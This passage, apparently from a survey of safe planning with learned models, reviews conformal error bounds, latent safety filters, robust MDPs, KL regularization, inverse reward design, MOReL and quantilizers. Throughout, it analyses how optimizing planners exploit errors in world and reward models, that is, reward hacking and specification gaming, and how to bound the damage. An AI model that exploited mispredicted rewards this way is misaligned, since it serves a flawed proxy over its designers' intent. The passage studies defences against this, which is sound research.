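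The tubes accounted for most of the improvement on Cube and Rope, while on Reacher, checking the constraint on the predicted path was enough. The samples are small, so even with no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence.

The absence of collisions on Rope is also far better than the theorem guarantees. Nath and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 10% on Reacher and Cube but 40% on Rope, so the theorem guarantees at most a 60% chance that a Rope plan stays inside its tube. Generous margins probably explain the absence of collisions better than the theorem does.

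Planning took 0.36 seconds per step on Reacher and Cube and 0.65 on Rope, while the steps in the training recordings were 0.02 to 0.05 seconds apart. This is too slow to control a moving robot at that rate, although a simulator can be paused during planning. The group did move a real rope with two robot arms, but only with the version of the planner without safety constraints.

### Errors where the planner chooses to go

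The calibration data came from a trained policy on Reacher, a scripted planner on Cube and random smooth movements on Rope. These trajectories did not come from a search against the learned model. But SLS² starts each step with a sampling search that compares 2,560 candidate plans on Reacher and Cube and 12,288 on Rope. If this search favors plans that the model mispredicts, the model's errors under SLS² will be larger than its errors on the calibration data, and the theorem's assumption will fail.

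A conformal bound can be valid for the calibration data and still be useless to a planner. If one transition in a thousand leads through a glass door, a bound with a 0.5% miss rate may fail on all of these transitions, but a wide search will tend to select them.

If the planner makes no transition more than M times as likely as it is in the calibration data (a density ratio of at most M), the miss rate grows at most M-fold. With M = 10, the limit on the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 5% per step, which adds up to 100% over 20 steps and guarantees nothing. Best-of-N sampling has a density ratio of up to N, so a search over ten candidates per step could be enough to void the guarantee.

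Nath and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and support it with the in-domain set and with calibration rollouts that have varied starts and goals. The in-domain set keeps the planner away from states unlike any in the data, but it doesn't restrict how often the planner visits rare states inside the set or which actions it takes in them. Plans that exploit a world model often pass through ordinary-looking states. An ellipsoid also fits the data only roughly. If every calibration drive follows the four corridors around a glass-walled courtyard, an ellipse that encloses the corridors also encloses the courtyard.

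Their comparison provides little evidence that the in-domain set helps. Among the planners without tubes, adding it lowered violations on Cube from 75.0% to 69.4% (two trials) and raised them on Rope from 22.2% to 30.6% (three trials). They didn't test SLS² without the in-domain set.

Varied starts and goals make the calibration rollouts representative of the tasks, but not of the planner's behavior. On Cube, the learned model tends to make the arm lift the cube, and the height limit forces the planner to do something else. This may have pushed the arm toward transitions that were uncommon in the scripted data, and both violations occurred on Cube. Nath and colleagues also describe the calibration set as held out, but they write in their implementation notes that it came from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the model had already fitted those transitions, its errors on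 them would underestimate its errors on new ones. The group shows individual rollouts that stay inside their tubes, but does not report how often errors under the planner exceeded the calibrated ellipsoids, which would test the assumption directly.

Collecting calibration data with the planner only partly solves the problem, because the new data change the error bound and the new bound changes the plans. Engineers can instead freeze the whole system, including its bound and search budget, and test it on random tasks. Twenty-nine runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 10% of the time. This result no longer applies if the planner gets more computing time.

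### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Another solution is to calibrate on the worst plan instead of a typical transition. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) treats a complete planning problem, with its map, start and goal, as one calibration example. Each example's score is the largest distance between the predicted and real trajectories, over all time steps and all plans that solve the problem according to the model. The method uses a quantile of these scores as a fixed margin around every obstacle and inside the edge of the goal region.

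Because the score covers every feasible plan, the guarantee does not depend on which plan the planner chooses, and in principle it holds for any amount of search. It requires only that the problems be exchangeable.

Nobody can execute every feasible plan, however, so in their tests Natraj and colleagues approximated the score with ten plans per problem, all from the same random planner that they later evaluated. Ten plans give a reasonable idea of that planner's behavior, but a planner that searches thousands of plans for the highest predicted reward could find one with a much larger deviation. Calibration also requires executing plans that may crash, because the right margin is not yet known.

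Calibration used 100 problems and testing used another 100, all in simulated maps with five round obstacles. For a quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances, about 80% of the returned plans succeeded when the target success rate was 30%, and all of them did when it was 90%. Planning without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. With a wider margin, the planner fails to find a plan more often, and the success rates count only the problems for which it returned one. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for those problems. If the allowed failure rate is 10% and the planner returns plans for half of the problems, up to 20% of those plans could fail.

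Their method assumes that the robot knows its position. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates error bounds over whole trajectories for vehicles that park by camera. Small networks convert the predicted latent states into positions and headings, and the current image into a map of unsafe areas. For each recorded trajectory, the method divides every position and heading error by the largest error of the same type at that time step in the training data. The trajectory's score is the largest of these ratios. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a target miss rate of 5%, the 951st smallest score sets the size of the tube around the predicted trajectory.

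The planner extends each candidate with a braking maneuver and keeps only as much of the original plan as the vehicle can follow and still stop safely, given the tube. It repeats this check on the final plan because the average of several safe plans may run into an obstacle that they pass on different sides.

The full method had no violations in 288 simulated parking trials, which puts the true violation rate below about 1% for these scenarios. It successfully parked a tractor with a trailer in 82.3% of trials. The success rate fell to 72.9% without the tubes, with some violations, and to 60.4% without the safety check, with violations in 34.4% of trials. A planner that only penalized low predicted clearance had violations in 41.7% of the tractor-trailer trials.

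Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidate plans at once. For the tractor with a trailer, the planner compares 3,840 candidates in each cycle. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan requires assuming that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which came from recorded controllers. The guarantee covers motion errors but not errors in the map of unsafe areas.

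### Updating the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether. After each step, the robot checks whether the error exceeded the current bound and changes the permitted miss rate accordingly:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ·(α − miss),

where α is the target, λ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. A lower α(t) gives a wider bound. With a target of 20% and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so one miss balances four hits. Over T steps, the share of misses can differ from 20% by at most 0.85/(0.05·T), or 17/T.

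This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including those a planner's search selects for, so a stronger search cannot invalidate it. But it limits only the average miss rate over time, so a robot could miss on no more than 20% of steps and still miss at the edge of a staircase.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to a latent safety filter. The method, ACoFi, compares the safety value predicted for an action with the value computed after the next image arrives. If the prediction was too optimistic, the filter requires a higher value to allow the next action. In a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, the vehicle was in states that the value function rated unsafe for 140 of 1,000 steps when the filter used a fixed threshold. ACoFi reduced this to 54 steps with a target miss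 rate of 50%, and to 20 steps with a target of 10%.

Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and both the guarantee and these counts refer to the learned safety value, not to actual collisions.

That distinction matters when the world model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested ACoFi on a simulated car that crashed after entering a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The value function had learned from the same wrong model, so its values before and after each step agreed, and ACoFi measured no error for several steps. A filter based on disagreement within an ensemble also failed, because all the ensemble's members made the same mistake.

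Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. This distance rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. Their filter uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent distances into a radius. It then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, the lowest value dropped, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

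They also ran 480 trials in which a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can, replaying recorded movements under each filter. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In simulation, with a vase in the arm's way, their filter often left the task unfinished after changes to the model's timing. They argue that stopping early is better than breaking the vase. That seems fair in this case, but stopping early would be a bigger problem for a task that has to finish.

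Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. They choose the cap from calibration trajectories, so the method again relies on the exchangeability assumption. In the simulated arm task, their theorem gives a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most 30% of an episode's steps plus 17 more, or 47 steps in a 100-step episode. They acknowledge that the method reacts to errors only after they appear and doesn't formally guarantee safety.

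### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter can meet any limit on accepted hazards by refusing nearly everything, so meeting the limit is little evidence that the filter is useful. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure the share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse to avoid hazards. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions, and define overlap as the share of safe transitions whose group also contains a hazard. If 45 of 100 safe transitions are in such groups, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 45 to accept no recorded hazard.

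Mootz and colleagues tested filters on a planner that pushes a ball through a maze to a goal, with a block in a random place. The ball brakes whenever the filter refuses an action. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking that follows, makes the ball touch a wall or the block. They compared filters that use the world model's own latent state, the latent state of a world model trained jointly on safety labels, or the output of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards.

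| Input to the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters meet the 2% target, but the one on the world model's latent state accepts 15.3% of the hazards that the block causes. The block is visible in the camera images, but the encoder leaves it out of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The latent-state filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting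 it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in 86% of pairs. Calibration can only make the latent-state filter refuse more actions, because it can't restore information that the encoder has discarded.

Lowering the limit on accepted hazards from 2% to 0.2% raises the share of safe actions refused from 30.2% to 66.8% for the world model's latent state, and from 16.1% to 28.0% for the separate encoder. The overlap depends on how many groups the latent states are divided into. For the separate encoder, it is 52% to 54% with half as many groups and 37% with twice as many, though the separate encoder has the lowest overlap each time.

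Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter with the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and reduced wall contacts to 6% of episodes and block contacts to 1%. However, its 2% limit applies to hazards among random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planner-proposed actions for future work.

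The constraint checker in SLS² also reads the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels, the same design that failed to track the block in the maze. The three SLS² tasks were easier for this design because the constraints concerned the position of the arm, the cube or the rope, which the model must represent to plan at all, and because the only obstacle stayed in one place.

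## Planning for the worst case over a set of rewards or dynamics

Constraint tightening and safety filters rule out dangerous plans, but the planner still ranks the remaining plans by predicted reward, so errors in the predictions affect the ranking. Worst-case planning instead scores each plan under the least favorable rewards or dynamics in the uncertainty set, then picks the plan with the highest score.

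### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has a set U of possible transition functions where an ordinary MDP has only one. The planner looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ],

where V(π, P) is the average return of π under the transition function P.

If the true dynamics belong to U, the real value of every policy is at least its worst-case value over U. This lower bound holds for all policies at once, so it holds for whichever policy a search selects, however long the search runs. A longer search can only raise the best lower bound found so far, although the real value of the chosen policy may still fall. Engineers who build U from data can rarely be certain that it contains the true dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if U contains them with 95% probability, the chosen policy's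 real value is at least its worst-case value with at least 95% probability.

To find the best policy, the planner solves the robust Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·( r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ) ].

Here v(s) is the worst-case value of starting in state s, and U(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state s′ after action a. The planner starts with a guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error in any state's value by at most γ.

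Suppose the parcel robot can take the corridor, which is worth 0.35, or head for a doorway, which is worth 0.66 if it is open and 0 if it is glass. The model gives an 80% chance that the doorway is open, so the doorway's expected value is 0.53 and an ordinary planner chooses it. If the data are compatible with any chance from 40% to 90%, the doorway's worst-case expected value is 0.26, and a robust planner takes the corridor. The robust planner would choose the doorway only if the lowest chance in that range were above 53%.

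### The price of treating each state separately

The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set U is rectangular, meaning that the possible dynamics after each state and action don't depend on the dynamics elsewhere. The planner can then find the worst case for each state and action separately. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the proof that this works to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

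Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a network of junctions with a reward only at the start. The worst dynamics delay the return to the start as long as possible, and they can delay it for a full tour of the junctions only if some route visits each one exactly once. No known efficient method can decide, for every network, whether such a route exists.

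Rectangularity also makes the planner too cautious, because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a robot has to carry one parcel through door A and another through door B, and a fan blows one of the doors shut, but nobody knows which. One parcel still arrives, so the trip always earns 1 point. A rectangular set allows door A to be shut when the robot is at A and door B to be shut when it is at B, so the worst-case value is 0. The planner would reject this trip in favor of one that guarantees 0.1 points. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such linked uncertainties are common in practice.

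A milder assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the errors of different actions in the same state depend on each other. Suppose one of two doors always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, and the robot returns to the start after each attempt. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory always picks a door at random and is worth 2.37. A policy that tries one door and remembers the result is worth 4.29. But if the set also includes every mixture of the two possibilities, it includes one in which each door works half of the time. The robot can't learn anything useful in that case, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Grand-Clément shows that for s-rectangular sets that include all mixtures, a policy without memory is always among the best. This makes planning easier, but the robot loses the benefit of learning from its attempts.

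Even with a well-chosen set, a worst-case planner may sacrifice a large reward under one model for a small gain under another. For example, it prefers a plan that earns 1 point under both of two models to a plan that earns 10 under the first and 0.9 under the second. That choice gains 0.1 points if the second model is right and loses 9 if the first one is. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead limits how far the chosen policy may fall below the optimum in each model.

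### How a set of rewards becomes a penalty

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain dynamics, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Let r̂ be the list of estimated rewards and d the list of visit counts. The predicted value is r̂·d, the sum of each estimated reward times its visit count. Suppose the true rewards are r̂ + e, where the error e has a Euclidean norm of at most ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e·d is at least −ρ‖d‖, and it equals −ρ‖d‖ when e points in the opposite direction to d. The worst-case value is therefore

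r̂·d − ρ‖d‖.

For example, suppose two states have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.9. Ten visits to the first state give a predicted value of 10 and a norm of 10. Five visits to each give a predicted value of 9.5 and a norm of 7.07.

| ρ | Worst case, ten visits to the first state | Worst case, five visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

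Visiting only the first state is better while ρ is below 0.5/2.93, or about 0.17. If the robot can divide its visits in any proportion, dividing them becomes worthwhile once ρ exceeds 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the best plan makes about 6.9 visits to the first state and 3.1 to the second, with a worst case of 8.2.

The shape of the set determines which plans the penalty discourages. If every reward has the same error bound, such as 0.1, every plan with ten visits loses 1 point, so the planner's choice doesn't change. If the bound differs by state, the planner lowers each state's reward by that state's bound, the same pessimism that earlier sections applied to unfamiliar answers.

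A Euclidean bound can be far too cautious in large problems. If each of 10,000 rewards may be off by 0.1, ρ has to be 10 to include every such error. A plan that spends equal time in 100 of these states then loses one point per visit in the worst case, because the set also includes errors concentrated entirely on those states.

For reward models that multiply features of an answer by learned weights, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from a bound on the error in the weights. The bound is loose for features that vary little among the language model's ordinary answers, because their weights are hard to estimate from the data. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary answers and another has 0.1, the penalty for one unit of the second is ten times as large.

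### Regularization as robustness

Many reinforcement learning methods add a regularization term to the objective, for example to keep a policy random or close to a base policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning for the worst case over a set of rewards is equivalent to planning with such a term, as long as the errors in different states are independent. If the error in the rewards for the actions in state s has a norm of at most α, the penalty in that state is α times the norm of the action probabilities. With two actions whose estimated rewards are 1 and 0.9, choosing at random beats always taking the first action once α exceeds about 0.17, as in the table.

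They extend the result to uncertain dynamics, where the penalty also grows with the values of the states, because a wrong transition can lose more reward when those values are large. On a 5×5 grid, planning with both penalties took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 119 seconds for a robust planner that searched for the worst case at every step. However, their proof that the method converges covers only small errors in the dynamics. With 25 states and γ = 0.99, the norm of the error can't exceed about 0.002.

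The KL penalty, which is standard in training language models, also corresponds to a set of reward errors. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe this set. Let Δ be the amount by which the model overrates an answer, with negative values for underrated answers, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The set contains every error for which

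the average of exp(Δ/β) over the base distribution ≤ 1.

For these errors, the policy's true reward is at least its predicted reward minus the KL penalty. The condition implies that the model doesn't overrate ordinary answers on average, so if it overrates some, it must underrate others.

In the earlier best-of-N example, the model overrates one answer in a thousand by about 1 point. If it rates all other answers correctly, this error is outside the set for every β. Even if it underrated all the others, at β = 0.1 the set would only include errors that overrate the rare answers by up to 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69 points.

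A weaker guarantee still holds for errors outside the set. Subtracting a constant from all the predicted rewards brings the error back into the set and lowers the floor by β·ln(average of exp(Δ/β)). The next table gives this reduction for the rare error and for a common one.

| Error in the reward model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | Limit for very large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates 0.1% of ordinary answers by 1 | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
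| Overrates half of ordinary answers by 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A strong KL penalty therefore protects well against large, rare errors, but not against a bias already common in ordinary answers, such as a preference for flattery, because staying close to the base distribution doesn't remove that bias.

In tasks with several steps, the usual KL penalty applies to the action probabilities in each state, so the condition must hold in each state separately. If the model overrates every action near a fire exit by the same amount, underrating in other states cannot balance that error. A KL penalty on the visit counts allows errors to balance across states.

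### Worst cases for learned reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The pessimistic score is −β·ln(average of exp(−score/β)), which is close to the average score when β is large and close to the lowest when β is near zero. Suppose three reward models in an ensemble give an answer 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.3. The average is 0.75, the lowest score is 0.3, and the pessimistic score at β = 0.2 is 0.55. An answer that all four models rate at 0.6 would rank below this one by average score, but above it by lowest score or pessimistic score.

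A set can also rest on how well the learned reward tracks the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take all rewards that have a correlation of r with the learned reward under a reference policy. They prove that a policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here m is the policy's gain in learned reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² is the average squared distance between its density ratio and 1 (twice the χ²-divergence defined earlier).

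Suppose the learned reward is normally distributed under the reference policy and r is 0.8. A policy that chooses at random from the top half of the reference policy's behavior is guaranteed to gain at least 0.28. One that chooses from the top tenth is guaranteed only to lose at most 0.06, and one that chooses from the top 1% to lose at most 3.6. The planner's score would reflect this decline, because the score it maximizes is the guarantee.

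In five simulated environments, policies trained with Liu and colleagues' method had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier penalty. This is partly because the new method optimizes the worst case directly, but its average rewards were also higher over a wide range of correlations. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does. Correlation under the reference policy gives no information about the rewards for that behavior, so the worst case has no lower limit.

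### Inverse reward design

These sets are all built around a learned or stated reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead ask which rewards a designer might have meant. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't score it sensibly, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

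Their planner treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, interpreted in the environment for which Alice wrote it. It assumes that she was likely to state a reward if the resulting behavior would do well by her true reward in that environment. The probability of a stated reward is proportional to

exp(c × true reward earned in the training environment),

where c is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward. If the training environment has no lava, candidates that differ only in their value for lava predict the same behavior there, so Alice's choice provides no evidence about which of them is right.

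Suppose the candidate reward functions assign a lava cell −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. A short route crosses one lava cell and earns 8 points elsewhere, while a longer route avoids lava and earns 6. The short route's average value is 8, so a planner that maximizes the average takes it. Its worst case is −2, so a worst-case planner takes the longer route. That planner would also avoid the cell if it contained a pot of gold, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as a limitation.

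"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In one test, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but the designer had no reason to set its weight during training. In another, two sensors agreed on all the training terrain, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A planner that took the designer's reward literally went to these lava cells when they were close, while inverse reward design led the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed.

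The hardest tests had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer used 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells to fit a reward that was linear in these numbers, the robot still mostly avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains and based the reward on its output. The classifier often labeled at least one lava cell as a target.

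A worst-case planner can use the worst of these candidates for the whole route or choose the worst one separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives lava −10 and ice +10, while another reverses these values. A route across one cell of each is worth 0 under both candidates, but −20 if the planner takes the worst value at each step. Rectangular sets lead to the same caution. The stepwise version still worked better in the experiments, probably because the planner used a limited sample of candidates and the stepwise version didn't need a single candidate that was bad for every new terrain.

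The worst case also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward function. Suppose route A is worth 3 and route B 2 under one candidate, while A is worth 0 and B 1 under the other. The worst-case planner picks B. Adding 5 to both values under the second candidate doesn't change their order, but the planner now picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's rewards relative to a reference. If the reference is the initial state, the robot stays put when it is very uncertain. Typical behavior in the training environment was the reference that gave the best results, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

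The method depends heavily on the candidate rewards, which were all linear in the features. If the features of lava lie halfway between those of dirt and the target, every linear reward that is higher for the target than for dirt is also higher for lava than for dirt, so considering the worst case doesn't help. The method also assumes a particular model of the designer's mistakes, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what else the planner needs, including the rewards the designer could have chosen and how the robot would have behaved under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

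### Stopping at poorly known transitions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applies worst-case planning to dynamics learned from a fixed set of recordings. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's total variation error is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown ones. The planner uses the learned model for known pairs. Any unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which the system can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. If this is the lowest reward the task allows, no real outcome can be worse than HALT.

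If the starting states are known, no policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its real value by more than

2γ·R_max·α/(1 − γ)²,

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, this is 1.8 points, and returns range from −10 to 10. Like the standard bound from the simulation lemma, it becomes nearly empty at a horizon of 100. The bound holds for all policies at once, and so for any amount of planning.

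The loss from this caution depends on how soon the best policy takes an unknown transition. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most about 0.1 points if that happens after 50 steps, but up to 11.8 points if it happens after five. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better in the worst case.

In the MOReL experiments with simulated walking and running robots, a planner without the HALT state at first did about as well as earlier methods. After a few hundred more rounds of optimization, its real performance dropped on three of the four robots. With the HALT state, performance stayed stable, and the predicted value never rose far above the real one. But the HALT state can't make up for missing data. On the four-legged Ant, MOReL scored 3,663 points with recordings from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with recordings of random actions.

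The theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments, because nobody knew the true error for each state-action pair. Kidambi and colleagues counted a pair as unknown if four dynamics models disagreed by more than a tuned threshold, which misses any mistake the models share. The original method also takes the reward function as given, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a version that learns it.

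*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stops at unreliable transitions in the same way, but gives a reward of 0 afterwards instead of a large penalty. This is cautious only if continuing would usually earn more than 0. For example, a robot that loses a point for every second it takes would score better by stopping immediately.

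### When the truth lies outside the set

A small mistake in the size of the set does limited damage. If a planner assumes ρ = 0.2 in the two-state example but the error has a norm of 0.3, the floor for five visits to each state drops from 8.1 to 7.4. With Liu and colleagues' method, if the planner assumes a correlation of 0.8 but it is really 0.5, the guaranteed gain of 0.28 for the top half becomes a possible loss of 0.12.

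Leaving a kind of error out of the set altogether is more serious. Suppose one plan in a thousand leaves a parcel in front of a fire exit, and every candidate reward gives those plans the highest score. The worst case over a hundred candidates is then as wrong as any one of them. As with a single learned reward, a planner that searches widely will probably find one of these plans and choose it.

More computation doesn't correct a set that excludes the true reward or dynamics either. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) apply worst-case planning to search at decision time, and the second also covers uncertain rewards. In its analysis, the sampling error in the worst-case reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. More samples therefore give a more accurate worst case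 over the chosen set, but they don't change which rewards the set contains.

As engineers enlarge the set, the worst-case return from acting falls. In the two-state example, once ρ exceeds about 1.35, every plan that visits either state has a negative worst-case return, so the robot does best to stay parked if that is certain to earn 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts designing objectives that tolerate a misspecified reward model among the field's most important open problems.

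## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options

A quantilizer limits how far a planner can depart from ordinary behavior, such as that of people who already do the job, on the assumption that this behavior rarely causes serious harm. Worst-case planning protects only against the rewards and dynamics its designers included, whereas a quantilizer doesn't require them to list what could be wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

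### Drawing from the top of the base distribution

A quantilizer ranks the options by predicted score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose human couriers cross the courtyard on 5% of trips, use the service elevator on 10% and take the main corridor on 85%, and the model ranks the routes in that order from best to worst. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the courtyard's 5% and half of the elevator's 10%, so the quantilizer takes each of these two routes half the time and never takes the corridor. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) specifies that options tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the couriers, and as q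 approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring route that they ever take.

MIRI presents the method as a formal version of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficer accepts any route that scores above some threshold, such as 0.8, so it could take a route through a glass door every time if that route scores above 0.8. It could also build a maximizer to reach its threshold, since maximizing is a very effective way to get an acceptable score. A quantilizer might build one too, but only rarely if doing so is rare under the base distribution.

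### Why harm grows at most 1/q-fold

Let D(a) be the base probability of option a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies the probability of each option above the cutoff by 1/q. Options at the cutoff gain less, and the others drop to zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. If c(a) is the harm that option a causes, and no harm is negative, then

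Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under ordinary behavior has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer.

The proof doesn't use the predicted scores, so the bound holds however wrong the reward model is and however many options the planner compares. More computing power can't weaken it unless the operator also lowers q. But the bound depends on the base distribution. If couriers block a fire exit on 5% of trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may block it on half of them.

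The bound also covers only harm, with no credit for hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to cases where the part of the true reward missing from the score can be positive. If this part averages at least −k under the base distribution and never exceeds b, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average predicted score minus

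k/q + b·(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.01, b = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 9.1 points, compared with 0.1 when there are no hidden benefits. Such a loss could occur if the lower-ranked 90% of ordinary behavior had a hidden benefit of 1 and the top 10% had a hidden harm of 9.1. Ordinary behavior would look almost harmless because its average hidden effect would be only −0.01, but the quantilizer chooses only from the top 10%.

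### The best plan against rare hidden costs

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among methods that limit harm in this way. The result amounts to worst-case planning when each option's true reward is its predicted score minus a hidden penalty. The uncertainty set contains every non-negative penalty function whose average under the base distribution is at most k.

The most damaging cost in the set falls entirely on the option with the largest density ratio. If that option has a base probability of 0.001, its cost can be 1,000k. A planner that chooses it 20 times as often as the base distribution does then loses 20k on average. So the worst-case value of any method is

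average predicted score − k × (largest density ratio).

Two methods with the same largest density ratio have the same penalty, so the one with the higher average score is better. A quantilizer has the highest average score possible when no ratio may exceed 1/q, because it gives the top-scoring option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until no probability is left.

The next table shows how q affects the guarantee when predicted scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k = 0.001.

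| q | Largest density ratio | Average predicted score | Worst-case average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 22 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

In this example the best q is √(2k), or about 0.045. At q = 0.002 the guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. If k is 0.5 or more, the best q is 1, and the planner should only imitate.

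Hidden harm of this kind differs from the bounded disturbances of robust control because it can be enormous if it is rare enough, whereas the corridor robot's error was at most 0.1 per step. With k = 0.001, an option that people choose once in a million decisions could do 1,000 units of hidden harm, and a maximizer might choose it every time. Robust control also keeps the robot off the wall on every run, while a quantilizer only limits the average harm.

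Engineers can estimate the average harm of ordinary behavior from records such as accident statistics, without knowing which options the model overrates. Very rare harms are still hard to rule out, because it takes about three million harmless decisions to show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million decisions.

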